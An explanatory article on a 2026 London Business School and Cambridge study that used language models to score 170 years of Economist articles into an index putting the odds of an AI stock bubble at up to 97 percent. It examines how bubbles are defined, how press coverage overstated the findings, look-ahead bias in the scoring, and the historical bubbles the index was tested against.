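# The London Business School and Cambridge study that put the odds of an AI stock bubble at up to 97 percent

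## What the study reported and what it means by a bubble

A stock market bubble is a rise in share prices well beyond what the companies' expected profits justify, driven by buyers who expect prices to keep rising. Investors have argued for several years over whether artificial intelligence (AI) stocks are in one. In November 2026 three economists from London Business School and the University of Cambridge, Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, offered an answer based on the archive of *The Economist*, a British weekly founded in 1843. They used language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) to score about 796,000 of its articles for signs of speculation. They then built a monthly bubble index from the scores, which measures how strongly the magazine's articles signal a bubble.

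The three posted their working paper on SSRN, a website where economists share drafts, usually before peer review. Grotteria and Othen (2026) presented the findings to business readers in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, published on London Business School's website on 25 November. Phillip Othen did not co-write the working paper. Press reports followed within days. Many of them draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

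The widely reported 97 percent figure is the probability that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026. According to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it came from a dynamic factor model, which explains how many data series move together using one or a few hidden factors that change over time. The same model gave 92 percent for the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. Two other models, which weigh the article scores differently, gave about 40 percent for September 2026. Sputnik describes the 97 percent figure as the most pessimistic of the three estimates, and not a scholarly consensus.

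The two alternative readings are also high. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) repeats a description of them as far above the historical average. Techkoll's piece is an AI-written Swedish summary of a report by the business outlet EFN, which drew on CNBC. Still, a 40 percent reading means AI stocks were more likely not in a bubble than in one, while a 97 percent reading leaves hardly any doubt that they were in one. London Business School's one-line description of its article gives only the 97 percent figure.

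### Why economists argue about the word

The usual definition of a bubble depends on fundamental value, meaning what a share is worth given the income it will bring its owner. In Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith says speculators ignore that income and pay foolish prices because they expect to sell soon to "an even bigger fool." He thinks this describes most AI stocks today.

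The trouble is that the income lies in the future. The simplest textbook formula shows how much hangs on guesses about it. If a share will pay a dividend *D* next year, dividends then grow at a constant rate *g* for ever, and investors require a yearly return of *r*, the share is worth

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

If investors require a 7 percent return, a share that will pay a $2 dividend next year is worth about $67 if dividends grow 4 percent a year, $100 if they grow 5 percent, and $200 if they grow 6 percent. Two analysts whose long-run growth forecasts differ by two percentage points can therefore disagree threefold about the price, and they cannot determine from today's data who is right. Anyone who calls the $200 price a bubble is claiming to know that dividends will not grow 6 percent a year.

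In *Volatility, Valuation Ratios, and Bubbles*, Gao and Martin (2021) used option prices, valuation ratios and interest rates to calculate the minimum growth in fundamentals that a rational investor would have to expect to be happy holding the market, rather than guessing at growth and computing a price. That minimum was unusually high in the late 1990s. It implied expectations of dividend growth that Gao and Martin considered unreasonable, which they presented as their own view. The method therefore narrows the argument a good deal, but someone still has to decide how much expected growth is unreasonable.

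Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate best known for the theory that market prices already reflect the information available to investors, has pressed the objection hardest. In *Are we in an AI bubble?*, a radio item from the American programme *Planet Money*, Guo (2026) replayed a 2013 interview in which Fama complained, "The word bubble drives me nuts, frankly," and challenged other economists to predict the next bubble.

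Fama's challenge is to identify bubbles while they are still growing, more often than luck would allow and with the false alarms counted. Past bubbles are easy to name because they ended in a crash, so "bubble" needs to pass this test if it is to mean more than "prices that later fell." On Fama's view of markets, this should be very hard, since investors who could see that a price was too high would sell and bring it down. Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School, who has worked on the problem for years, defines a bubble, as Guo reports it, as a market that gets carried away, but warns that markets often get excited for good reason. The bubble index is another attempt at Fama's challenge, using journalists' words instead of prices.

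Some theorists use the word "bubble" without implying that investors are foolish. In *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2026) modeled the arrival of a technology whose benefits spill over to every industry, as those of electricity and IT did and those of AI may. Stock bubbles inevitably appear in their model, even though the people in it expect that the bubbles may collapse. Such an AI bubble would be a by-product of the technology's usefulness. Grotteria and colleagues seem to hold a compatible view. According to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a short report on a Chinese financial site, they stress that AI is enormously productive and that investors are still working out what it is worth. The internet was also productive, but many of the companies that drew large investments in the 1990s did not survive.

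The press accounts give no formal definition of a bubble from the paper. The closest is a statement relayed by Techkoll, which cautiously applies the ordinary definition: the rapid rise in AI stocks, together with heavy investment in data centres and computing, raises concern that valuations rest partly on speculative expectations rather than underlying fundamentals.

The test of the index also implies a working definition of a bubble. The researchers took 22 historical episodes in ten countries, treated them as true bubbles, and checked whether the index was high during them. They include the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com boom and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. "A 97 percent probability of a bubble" therefore means something close to "very probably a period like those." Readers who doubt, as Fama does, that all 22 were bubbles have reason to doubt the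 probability too, even if the statistics are good.

### Whether, when and how far

Much of the coverage confused the question of whether AI stocks are in a bubble with when the bubble will end and how far prices will fall. The 97 and 40 percent figures apply only to the first question.

A crash is a large, fast fall in prices. It can happen without a bubble, for instance when a war or a banking failure reduces what companies are worth. A bubble can also deflate slowly, with prices standing still for years while profits catch up.

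Techkoll reports that the researchers themselves distinguish identifying a bubble from predicting when it will burst. London Business School's headline omits that distinction. In it, the School writes of the bubble "bursting" and tells readers to expect a "major market collapse," and the page's description adds that leaders should prepare for a crash. Techkoll's report is third-hand, but The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, also concluded from other coverage that none of the study's figures measures the probability of an imminent crash or a wider downturn. Grotteria and Othen share the byline on the School's article, but that does not show who chose the headline.

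The School's advice is easier to defend than its headline. A company can sensibly prepare for a crash without knowing when it will come, or even thinking it likely, if a crash would do the company enough harm. A 40 percent chance of a bubble might be reason enough. But the readings cannot support the claim that the bubble has begun to burst. AI stocks did fall between September and the article's publication, but their prices show that without the index.

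Other outlets went further. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, wrote for the technology site Futurism that the world might now be watching the bubble implode. In the headline of *Une étude estime à 97 % la probabilité que les actions liées*, the French site Developpez.com said the study pointed to a major crash. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал claimed in the title of *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026) that scientists had proved the AI bubble exists. Its article retells Wilkins's but adds its own conclusion. Grotteria had said that the question is whether journalists "are warning louder than usual," and that right now they are. 24 Канал concluded from this that the bubble will burst very soon, although Grotteria's remark was not about timing.

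The dot-com years show that someone can be right that a bubble exists and still misjudge when it will burst. *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, an essay from the investment firm Acadian, collects *New York Times* headlines from the period. In January 1999 the newspaper reported that economists rejected the idea of a stock market bubble. On 31 March 2000 it ran an interview with Franco Modigliani, another Nobel laureate, who was sure there was one and had begun selling stocks about a year before. Over that year the Nasdaq Composite, an American index heavy with technology companies, roughly doubled, and it passed 5,000 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen to about 1,100. Modigliani sold well before the peak but still did much better than anyone who held on until October 2002.

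Professional investors often cannot wait that long. CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, a guide for investors from the Shanghai business school, gives two examples. Michael Burry, who foresaw the collapse of subprime mortgages in 2007, had large paper losses before he was proved right. Julian Robertson recognised the technology bubble in the late 1990s and closed his fund just before it burst. Such cases are also the standard reply to Fama. If betting against a bubble can ruin an investor who is right about it, prices may stay too high even when many people know they are.

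According to CEIBS, the Bank of England and Goldman Sachs International reached different conclusions in reports published in London on the same day in October 2025. The Bank warned of an elevated risk of a fall in share prices.

Modigliani told the *Times* that the final test would be whether the collapse came, and that he was wrong if it did not. He set no deadline. Unlike a forecast of a crash within six months, the claim that September 2026 was a bubble month has no date by which it can be checked. If AI stocks drift sideways for five years, people on both sides will be able to say they were right.

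According to European Central Bank research that Randall (2026) reported on in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, a correction in AI stocks could be severe whether today's valuations are rational or speculative. In the dividend formula, the share that was worth $200 on expected growth of 6 percent is worth $100 on expected growth of 5 percent. Investors who lower their forecast by one point therefore halve the price, even if both the
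original forecast and the revision were reasonable.

The fall can deepen when many investors leave technology-heavy funds at once, because the funds have to sell shares to pay them, and prices can drop faster than any change in the companies' prospects would justify. A low bubble probability would not make AI stocks safe to hold. But Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, which covers the same research, goes a little too far in concluding that the bubble debate "may be beside the point" for someone worried about losses. Whether prices rest on speculation affects how likely a fall is and whether prices recover afterwards.

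### From articles to a forecast

Journalism might help predict bubbles because most theories of bubbles depend on what investors believe, and prices reflect those beliefs only indirectly. *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023), an earlier attempt to predict bubbles from text, argued that market narratives can reflect investors' state of mind and connect it to economic events. Grotteria and colleagues apply a similar idea to a much longer record.

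A language model goes through the roughly 796,000 articles and, as Wilkins reports, picks out about 468,000 that discuss financial markets in substance. It scores each of those on several measures, including whether it mentions specific financial indicators and how intense its speculative narratives are. The researchers turn the scores into the bubble index. The archive behind the index runs from 1843 to 2013, and by Sputnik's account they extended the index to September 2026. They test it against the 22 labelled bubbles by checking whether it is higher in bubble months than in ordinary ones. Three statistical models then produce a bubble probability, or reading, for a particular month. The researchers also compare the index with later Nasdaq returns, and Techkoll reports that high values have tended to precede lower returns over the next 12 to 24 months.

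## How language models turned Economist articles into bubble scores

### From the archive to a monthly figure

The 796,000 articles average about 90 per weekly issue over 170 years, so they must include most of what the magazine printed, from long editorials to short notes on the markets. The researchers therefore do not seem to have started from hand-picked articles about bubbles. Hand-picking them would have made the index look better at finding bubbles than it is.

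A language model selected about 468,000 financial articles, or 59 percent of the archive. That is a large share for a magazine that also covers elections, wars, science and books. The magazine's history may explain some of it. James Wilson, a Scottish businessman, founded it to campaign for free trade, and from 1845 its full title included the words "Bankers' Gazette, and Railway Monitor." The filter was probably also broad, keeping routine reports on interest rates and share prices along with articles about speculation. The routine reports are useful because they show the magazine's tone when nobody is alarmed.

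An invented article from October 1999 about an online grocer shows what would pass the filter. The company has never made a profit, but its shares tripled on their first day of trading. The writer compares the share price with the company's sales, notes that small investors are borrowing to buy shares, quotes a regulator's warning and asks how long the excitement can last. An invented report on an Indonesian election that mentions the falling rupiah in one sentence probably would not pass.

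Wilkins's account mentions financial indicators and speculative narratives. CFi.CN also lists four kinds of language that the researchers had the model identify: excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators and investor mania. The grocer article has all four. It might then score 8 for the intensity of its speculative narrative, on a scale from 0 to 10 that is also invented.

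The researchers also seem to have had the model estimate how likely a crash seems from each article. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) quotes Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*, who wrote that the articles imply, on average, about a 20 percent chance of a major market collapse within six months. Suppose the grocer article gets 35 percent.

This score probably depends more than the others on the choice of language model. Journalists rarely put a percentage on a crash, so the model has to convert a phrase such as "looks frothy" into a number, and one model might give 10 percent where another gives 30. According to Nangle, the implied probability never falls below 12 percent in 170 years. The magazine may always carry some worried articles, but the model may also seldom give a number near zero to any article that mentions risk. A constant upward bias does little harm to comparisons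 between months, and the study's main claim is such a comparison. It holds that a bubble is much more likely when the intensity of the coverage rises well above its past levels. The bias would matter more if readers treated the 20 percent as a record of what journalists believed.

The last step is to combine a month's scores into one figure. After the filter, an average month has about 230 articles. If the others implied a 20 percent chance of a crash on average, and every article counted equally, the grocer article's 35 percent would raise the month's average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To raise the average from 20 to 30 percent, about a third of the articles would have to imply 50 percent. An index built this way responds to a change of tone across much of the magazine but hardly at all to one alarming essay. It also doesn't measure the volume of coverage, which often rises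 sharply in a boom. If the magazine doubled its coverage of the stock market but kept its tone, the average would stay the same.

None of the press accounts names the language model, gives its instructions or describes the actual scales and averaging rule. Wilkins calls the model "specially-trained," which could mean that the researchers trained it further on articles they had scored by hand, or only that they wrote careful instructions for a general-purpose model. Hand scores would be open to hindsight bias, since anyone who scores an article from 1999 today knows what happened in 2000. The researchers could check either method by having a second model, from another company, score the same articles and seeing whether the two monthly series rise and fall together.

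### What carried the index to September 2026

The archive apparently ends in 2013, thirteen years before the month that made the study famous. Techkoll and Sputnik both give that end date, and it fits London Business School's description of 170 years of financial journalism, since an archive that ran to 2026 would cover 183. If the date is right, the 97 percent figure is based on material outside the archive's 796,000 articles.

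Sputnik is the only one of these outlets to mention how the researchers extended the index from 2013 to 2026. It uses a Chinese verb that can mean either "calculated" or "extrapolated," and does not report what they based the calculation on. If the researchers scored *Economist* articles published since 2013 with the same model and instructions, the reading for September 2026 is comparable with the one for 2000. If they switched to another publication, some of the rise may come from the switch. If they projected the index forward from share prices or valuations, the 97 percent figure does not measure recent journalism and depends on the assumption that prices and press warnings still move together as they did before 2013.

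Grotteria said that journalists are now warning more loudly than usual, which would be an odd claim to make without having scored any recent articles. Most likely, the researchers did score recent journalism rather than rely purely on projection, and *The Economist* is the natural candidate, but the press accounts do not establish either point.

The Economist's language may have changed over time. Financial writers may have used the word "bubble" more freely since the housing crash of 2008, which would have made the index drift upward for reasons unrelated to AI. The monthly values from 2014 to 2025 would help to show whether this happened, but no press account gives them. An index that stayed low for most of those years and then climbed with AI share prices would be much better evidence of an AI bubble than one that had been high since 2014.

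It is also unclear how far the scores concern AI shares in particular. CFi.CN and Developpez.com apply the 97 percent figure to AI-related stocks, and London Business School writes of an "AI financial bubble." But the kinds of language that CFi.CN lists could appear in an article about any market, so one about reckless corporate lending or Sydney house prices could raise the index as much as one about chipmakers. The wording that Wilkins quotes from the paper is also general, stating that the method "warns of significant concerns about a financial bubble."

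This generality allows the researchers to compare railway shares in the 1840s with houses in the 2000s, but it also means the index cannot identify which asset is in a bubble. Unless the researchers scored articles about AI separately, which none of the coverage describes, "AI bubble" is an interpretation of a high reading for markets as a whole. That interpretation is reasonable, since AI companies were the main story in the stock market in 2026, but the reading does not by itself show that the language model rated AI companies' prospects as poor.

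The same question arises for countries. The labelled bubbles come from ten countries, and a boom in one that the magazine covered in two articles a month would barely move a single worldwide average. Separate series for each country would avoid this, but some would be based on very few articles.

Leland Bybee (2023), then at Yale, used language models to generate economic expectations from historical news and built a measure of sentiment from them covering 120 years. He then looked at industries whose shares had risen steeply at some point in the past century. Those more exposed to this sentiment were more likely to crash and had lower returns afterwards. A similar calculation for AI shares would bear more directly on whether they are in a bubble, which is what investors are asking, than a general index does.

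### Hindsight in the scores

The invented grocer article is dated October 1999, but the language model that scores it comes from the 2020s, and its training text includes many accounts of the dot-com crash. The 35 percent may therefore partly reflect what later writers said about companies like this one, as well as the article's own words. Researchers call this look-ahead bias or look-ahead leakage, which occurs when a model's output draws on information about later events that a reader at the time could not have had.

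Leakage would make the historical test too easy. If the model scores articles from the months before famous crashes slightly higher, and warnings that came to nothing slightly lower, the index will separate bubbles from ordinary times better than any reader could have at the time. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in finance, warns that performance estimates of this kind fail to carry over to real markets. A model that seems strong when researchers test it on randomly chosen dates can do much worse when they test it in chronological order.

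To measure the effect, *DatedGPT* (2026) compared language models trained only on text from before each test period with versions of the same models trained on later text as well. When the paper's own instruction-following model was used to predict share returns, training on later text raised the strategy's return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), a gain of about a sixth. The Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's return with how much it fluctuates, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Another model, PIT-4B-FT, had a much larger proportional gain in return, from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points. Only ChronoGPT, which performed poorly overall, showed no such pattern.

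A sceptic might reply that the later versions simply had better training data. The *DatedGPT* researchers think this unlikely, partly because one of the model families showed no steady improvement in its leak-free versions after 2014. They also split each prediction in two. If *s*ᵇ is the prediction of the model trained on later text and *s*ᶠ that of its leak-free counterpart, then

*s*ᵇ = *s*ᶠ + (*s*ᵇ − *s*ᶠ)

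and the term in brackets isolates what the later text added. For their own instruction-following model, that term carried a premium of 26.4 basis points.

These experiments concern share returns, so the figures do not transfer directly to bubble scores. Leakage should hardly affect some of the scores, such as whether an article mentions a company's price relative to its sales, because the model can find the answer in the article. Leakage is a much greater risk for the implied chance of a crash, because that score is close to a forecast and the crashes of 1929 and 2000 appear in far more modern text than the return of an ordinary share does.

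*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) models the leakage of memorised outcomes into forecasts as proportional to *γ* × *L*. *L* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a model has memorised the outcome for a given company and period, and *γ* measures how readily memorised material flows into the model's forecasts. If *γ* is zero, memorisation has no effect on the forecasts, even when *L* is high. As expected of a measure of memory, the measured *L* drops sharply for periods after the end of the model's training text.

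For the bubble index, *L* must be high for 1929 and 2000 and lower for a forgotten boom in a small market. One could therefore check whether the index does much better on famous bubbles than on obscure ones of similar size. If it does, *γ* is probably above zero, although the gap may also arise because the magazine wrote more, and more perceptively, about the bubbles that became famous.

The study's results suggest that the scores mostly reflect what the magazine wrote, including its false alarms, rather than hindsight. A model that used hindsight freely would have assigned almost no risk to the many months that were not followed by a crash. But according to Nangle, the implied probability of a collapse is around four times the historical frequency and never drops below 12 percent. Hindsight could still have given a smaller boost to the scores for the months before the best-known crashes.

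Bybee's results support a similar argument. The expectations he generated from old news closely match existing surveys and reproduce many of the errors that real forecasters made. A model drawing on actual outcomes would have avoided those errors. This is good evidence but not proof, because modern text also describes what people used to believe, and a model could have learned those beliefs from it.

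*Crash Narratives* (Kim, Goetzmann and Shiller, 2023) examined how stories about crashes in the financial press affect investors. William Goetzmann and Robert Shiller of Yale, with Dasol Kim of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tried to keep a language model's knowledge of later events out of the results by controlling the context in which they tested the stories. Their choice of outcome also helps. They looked at how likely investors thought a crash was when surveyed the day after such a story appeared, and a language model will have learned far less about one day's survey answers than about the crash of 1929.

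Other researchers avoid leakage by testing a model only on news from after its training text ends. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) did this with headlines and GPT-4. Portfolios based on its scores moved the right way on about 90 percent of days, counting the initial market reaction, which is too fast to trade on. This method doesn't work for an archive that ends in 2013, because the training text of every current model ends later than that.

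Researchers can also train a separate model for each period. The *DatedGPT* team did this with about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model, but finding that much text from before the railway mania would be very hard. Hiding names and dates is easier. *Agentic Trading* describes tests of such "blindfolded" models, and according to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), Glasserman and Lin found in 2023 that removing company names could even improve predictions, because a model's general associations with a company had interfered with its scoring of the news. With the grocer article, however, someone would have to remove the internet as well as the company and the year, which would leave little of the article.

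The press accounts mention no safeguards of these kinds. This is weak evidence that the study had none, because reporters seldom cover such details. Still, it would not be unusual for a study to omit them. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which sets out a way to test AI agents in finance, reports that few papers on financial language models discuss these biases at all.

The models that scored the September 2026 articles could not have learned what happened to AI stocks afterward, and *FINCOSMOS* cites evidence that models' knowledge can end months earlier than their makers report. If hindsight raised the scores for 1999 and 2000, the 2026 articles scored about as high without it, which makes the comparison with the dot-com peak more worrying. But the researchers used the historical months to work out what a high index value implies. If hindsight made the index look more reliable in those months than it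 was, the probabilities for 2026 will be too close to certainty.

Bubble scores can also be contaminated without any knowledge of the future. A recent model's training text contains several years of argument about whether AI is a bubble, so the model might give a dry report on a chipmaker's earnings a higher bubble score than the report's wording justifies. The end date of the training text does not prevent this. Researchers could measure the effect by replacing "AI" with the name of an invented technology in a sample of articles and scoring them again.

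### One British weekly

Few publications have covered markets in many countries without a long break since the 1840s. Using only one ensures that the index doesn't rise because the researchers added a newspaper with more enthusiastic coverage partway through.

*The Economist* prints most of its articles unsigned, in a common style and from a broadly shared outlook, so 230 articles in a month are far from 230 independent opinions. If the crash probabilities of individual articles typically differed from the average by 15 percentage points, and those differences were independent, averaging 230 articles would reduce the random error to about 1 point. But if a new finance editor's gloomier view raised every article's crash probability by 5 points, averaging would not reduce that shift, and the index would show it as a higher risk of a crash.

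The magazine's outlook may matter too. It was founded to argue for free trade, so it might be quicker to see folly in a boom fed by government subsidies or cheap official credit than in one led by private investors. The accounts of the study do not mention any test of this.

Two American newspapers provide better evidence that the choice of publication matters. In *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021) extracted economic narratives from 7 million *New York Times* articles over 150 years and 2 million *Wall Street Journal* articles over 130 years. In the *Times*, talk of panic predicted higher market returns. Their combined narrative index also had predictive power in the *Journal*, but there the narrative about stock bubbles predicted lower returns. Mai and Pukthuanthong attribute such differences to newspapers tailoring their stories to their readers. An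 index of bubble talk could therefore look like a useful warning or a poor one depending on which archive a researcher used.

Mai and Pukthuanthong also adjusted for changes in the meaning of words, which are a serious problem over 170 years. A Victorian writer could express grave doubts about a railway company in a long, courteous sentence that a language model trained mostly on modern text might score as mild. Comparing the index with its "own history" helps somewhat, but only if that history is recent enough. If September 2026 is compared with the whole archive rather than the previous twenty years, modern prose is still being measured against prose from the 1850s. The press accounts do not give the period used.

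Journalists can also affect the sentiment that the index is meant to measure. Kim and colleagues found that investors thought a stock market crash more likely the day after crash stories appeared, and that such stories were associated with more internet searches about crashes. If *The Economist* has some of the same influence, its articles both report investors' fears and help cause them. Similar scores from newspapers with different readers would make it less likely that the index reflects one magazine's habits, but they would not remove this problem, because journalists also read one another.

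## The 22 past bubbles the index was tested against

To test the index, the researchers had to decide which past months were bubble months. Together, the press accounts name only four of the 22 bubbles. None gives the study's start and end months or explains where the researchers got them, so the dates below are the commonly used ones.

| Episode | Usual dates | What rose in price | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
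| British railway mania | 1843 to 1845 | Shares in railway companies | Techkoll |
| US savings and loan crisis | 1980s to early 1990s | Commercial property, bought with loans from savings institutions | Wilkins |
| Dot-com boom | 1995 to 2000 | Internet, technology and telecoms shares | Techkoll, Wilkins |
| Housing boom before the financial crisis | Late 1990s to 2006 | Houses, and securities backed by mortgages | Techkoll, Wilkins |

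The savings and loan crisis is almost certainly one of the 22, because Wilkins quotes a passage from the paper that includes it among the "historical bubble episodes" the index identifies.

The other 18 are hard to identify. *A Short History of Bubbles* (2025), an investment commentator's list, has eight entries, two of which (the Dutch tulip mania of 1637 and the Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of 1720) predate *The Economist*. That leaves the railway mania, the Florida land boom of the 1920s, the Wall Street crash of 1929, Japan's boom of the 1980s, the dot-com boom and the housing boom. Even if the researchers used all six and the savings and loan crisis, 15 episodes would still be missing.

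Those 15 could be lesser-known booms, or the same boom counted in several countries. House prices soared in Ireland, Spain and Britain in the 2000s as well as in the United States, and Germany also had a technology share boom in the late 1990s. If the list has several such repeats, the test has fewer than 22 independent cases, because some cases would share the same events and often the same articles.

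### Railways, websites and houses

In the railway mania, British investors bought shares in companies that planned to build new lines. They usually paid a small deposit and owed the rest when construction began, which let people of modest means take on large commitments. Railway share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, and by 1850 they had fallen about two thirds from their peak. Parliament approved thousands of miles of track during the boom. Companies never built about a third of it, but many of the completed lines still carry trains.

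The railway bubble is an awkward case for the index because *The Economist* was less than two years old when railway shares peaked, so there was almost no past coverage to compare with. The researchers can compare those months with later decades, but a reader at the time could not.

The dot-com boom, like the railway mania, began with a real change in technology. The Nasdaq Composite rose from about 1,000 in 1995 to a peak in 2000, then fell 78 percent. The wider American market fell less: *The AI Bubble Monitor #1* (2026), from the Washington think tank CEPR, puts the S&P 500's fall at almost 50 percent, from a peak of 43.8 times earnings by Robert Shiller's measure.

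The telecoms company Global Crossing shows what could survive such a fall. *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) retells its history for investors. Founded in 1997, the company sold shares to the public 18 months later and laid fibre-optic cable across 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network fully funded, but it went bankrupt 221 days later. Shareholders got nothing, though the founder had already sold about $700 million of stock. Much of the network is still in use.

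In the housing boom, Americans bought homes with mortgages that many could repay only if prices kept rising, and banks sold bundles of those mortgages to investors around the world. National house prices rose about 85 percent between 2000 and 2006 and fell about 27 percent by early 2012. The swing was far smaller than in the other two episodes, but it did much more damage because households and banks had paid for the houses with borrowed money. Many lenders failed, and millions of families lost their homes.

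*Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang, 2026) separates bubbles that may help long-term growth from destructive ones. The railway and fibre network bubbles plausibly belong in the helpful group, since later users got expensive infrastructure that the original investors had paid for. The case for including the housing boom is weak.

AI most resembles the railways in what companies are building and the dot-com boom in what investors are buying. Data centres, like railway lines, cost a great deal before they earn anything, and nobody knows how much traffic they will carry. But the chips that account for much of a data centre's cost become outdated within several years, whereas a railway embankment is useful for a century and buried fibre for decades. If AI companies failed as Global Crossing did, their successors would inherit buildings, power connections and a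 lot of ageing hardware.

The comparison with 2000 depends on whether one uses forecast or past profits. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (November 2026) showed that prices relative to forecast profits had fallen considerably, particularly for the seven large technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven. But the S&P 500 was still very expensive on Shiller's measure, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. So AI companies look much less like the unprofitable websites of 1999, but only if analysts' forecasts are right.

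The asset manager GMO (2026) describes a recurring sequence of obvious innovation, euphoria, over-investment and severe decline in railways, electricity, radio and the internet, and thinks AI is going through it. The list is persuasive partly because GMO chose innovations that ended in a market collapse, which leaves out those that made investors steadily richer.

### Hindsight in the labels

The list of 22 past bubbles may leave out booms that ended well, because people usually call a boom a bubble only after it crashes.

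The Dow Jones index, for example, roughly doubled between September 1953 and April 1956. In 1955 a US Senate committee held hearings on whether the market was heading for another crash like that of 1929, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had just written a history of that crash, testified. No such crash came, and at its low in 1957 the Dow was still more than 60 percent above its 1953 level. Journalists who warned of a bubble in 1955 had much the same reasons as those who warned in 1928, but hardly anyone would now list 1955 as a bubble.

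Goetzmann, who describes bubbles as "booms that went bad," has made this criticism of bubble history in general. In *Bubble Investing* (2015), he argued that looking only at crashes that followed a large rise makes the bad outcomes stand out. He instead looked at all the large rises, using returns for 42 stock markets from 1900 to 2014. After a market had doubled, the chance that it gave back its gains was about 10 percent, and a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times.

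Hindsight affects the dates as well as the choice of episodes. The dot-com bubble lasted 63 months if it began in January 1995, but only 18, all of them frenzied, if it began in October 1998. With the earlier date, the index has to be high even in years when the boom had barely started. The end date of the housing boom is just as debatable. House prices peaked in 2006, share prices peaked in October 2007, and Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. *A Short History of Bubbles* puts the peak in 2008–09, when American house prices had already been falling for about two years.

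A late end date would make the index look more accurate than it is. Articles from the autumn of 2008 are full of alarm because banks were failing, so a high index value in those months reflects the magazine's reporting of a collapse, which is much easier than spotting a bubble while prices are rising. The researchers could rule this out by ending each labelled bubble at the peak in prices, but the press accounts do not mention whether they did.

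The savings and loan crisis is the clearest example of this problem, since its usual name refers to the collapse. American savings institutions had lent for decades at fixed rates, lost money when interest rates rose around 1980, and then tried to recover by making riskier loans, many of them on commercial property. More than a thousand failed. The crisis included a property boom, especially in Texas, but for much of the period it was mainly a matter of insolvent lenders and the cost to taxpayers.

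Journalists also cover credit crises and stock manias differently, writing about bad loans, bank runs and rescues in the first and valuations, new share issues and amateur investors in the second. If the index was high in the 1980s because regulators were warning about savings institutions, that success adds little support to a high value in 2026 that comes from worries about chipmakers' share prices.

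The two can overlap. *The year the bubble burst* (Edwards, 2026) reviews Liaquat Ahamed's history of the crash of 1873. Lenders in Europe and America had financed a railway boom, which Edwards likens to today's data centres, and then put money into land in Germany and Austria and lent to governments in South America, Turkey and Egypt. Shares and bonds collapsed together, and waves of banks failed. AI companies have also borrowed to build data centres, so the boom of 2026 involves debt as well as share prices. But an investor cannot use an index that counts every kind of financial trouble as a bubble to judge whether a crash would resemble 2000 or 1873.

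The test may also be circular. People remember some booms as bubbles partly because journalists at the time described them that way and historians later relied on those accounts. If a boom was on the researchers' list for that reason, *The Economist*'s articles helped to produce both the label and the index value that the researchers checked against it.

### Labels from a rule

An alternative is to set a rule based on prices and accept every episode that meets it, including the ones nobody remembers. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) did this in *Bubbles for Fama*, in answer to Fama's challenge. They searched the returns of American industries from 1926 to 2014 for every case in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They then checked whether a crash followed, defined as a fall of 40 percent or more within the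 next two years.

They found 40 such run-ups, and a crash followed 21 of them. When the industry had beaten the market by 150 percentage points instead of 100, the chance of a crash rose to about 80 percent.

Fama was right that a sharp rise does not, on average, lead to unusually low returns, because the industries that escaped a crash did well enough to offset those that did not. But Greenwood and colleagues also found some support for his critics, since a sharp rise makes a crash much more likely without making a further boom more likely. They could partly predict which industries would crash from how volatile the shares were, how often investors traded them, how many new shares companies issued and the path that prices had taken. Even in the 21 cases that crashed, though, prices rose another 30 percent on average before they peaked, so an investor who sold as soon as a run-up met the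 rule would typically have missed further gains.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extended this analysis to 2024 and repeated it on industry data from 1871 to 1938, which Greenwood's team had mostly not used. The earlier findings held up in both cases. It also examined the American market as a whole back to 1792, defining a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the gains. Such bubbles were extremely rare. Booms did not reliably predict crashes, but they predicted more volatile prices afterwards, and so a higher chance of both large gains and large losses.

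The two papers differ more in emphasis than in substance. Crashes followed 21 of 40 run-ups, far more than usual, but that still puts the odds of a crash in any one industry at only about even. Whole markets also seldom rise as steeply as a single industry, which helps explain why Goetzmann finds so little danger in market-wide booms. The industry results seem more relevant to AI, although AI companies make up so much of the American market that it is harder to separate the industry from the market.

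Which of the three episodes count as bubbles depends on the definition. If a bubble must reverse its gains, railway shares qualify because they doubled and then fell by two thirds, to below where they had started. The Nasdaq also qualifies because it gave back nearly everything it had gained since 1995. American house prices do not qualify because, after rising 85 percent and falling 27 percent, they were still about a third higher than in 2000. Goetzmann and colleagues wrote their definition for shares and might not apply it to houses, but it would exclude one of the best-known bubbles on the researchers' list.

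This rule would probably shorten the list a good deal, leaving fewer cases to test the index against. If it halved the list, the researchers would have 11. The 22 labelled bubbles fill about 4 percent of the ten countries' combined 1,700 years, assuming each lasted three years. If a model's estimate of how common bubbles are came from these labels, a shorter list would lower that estimate, and the model could give a lower probability for the same articles.

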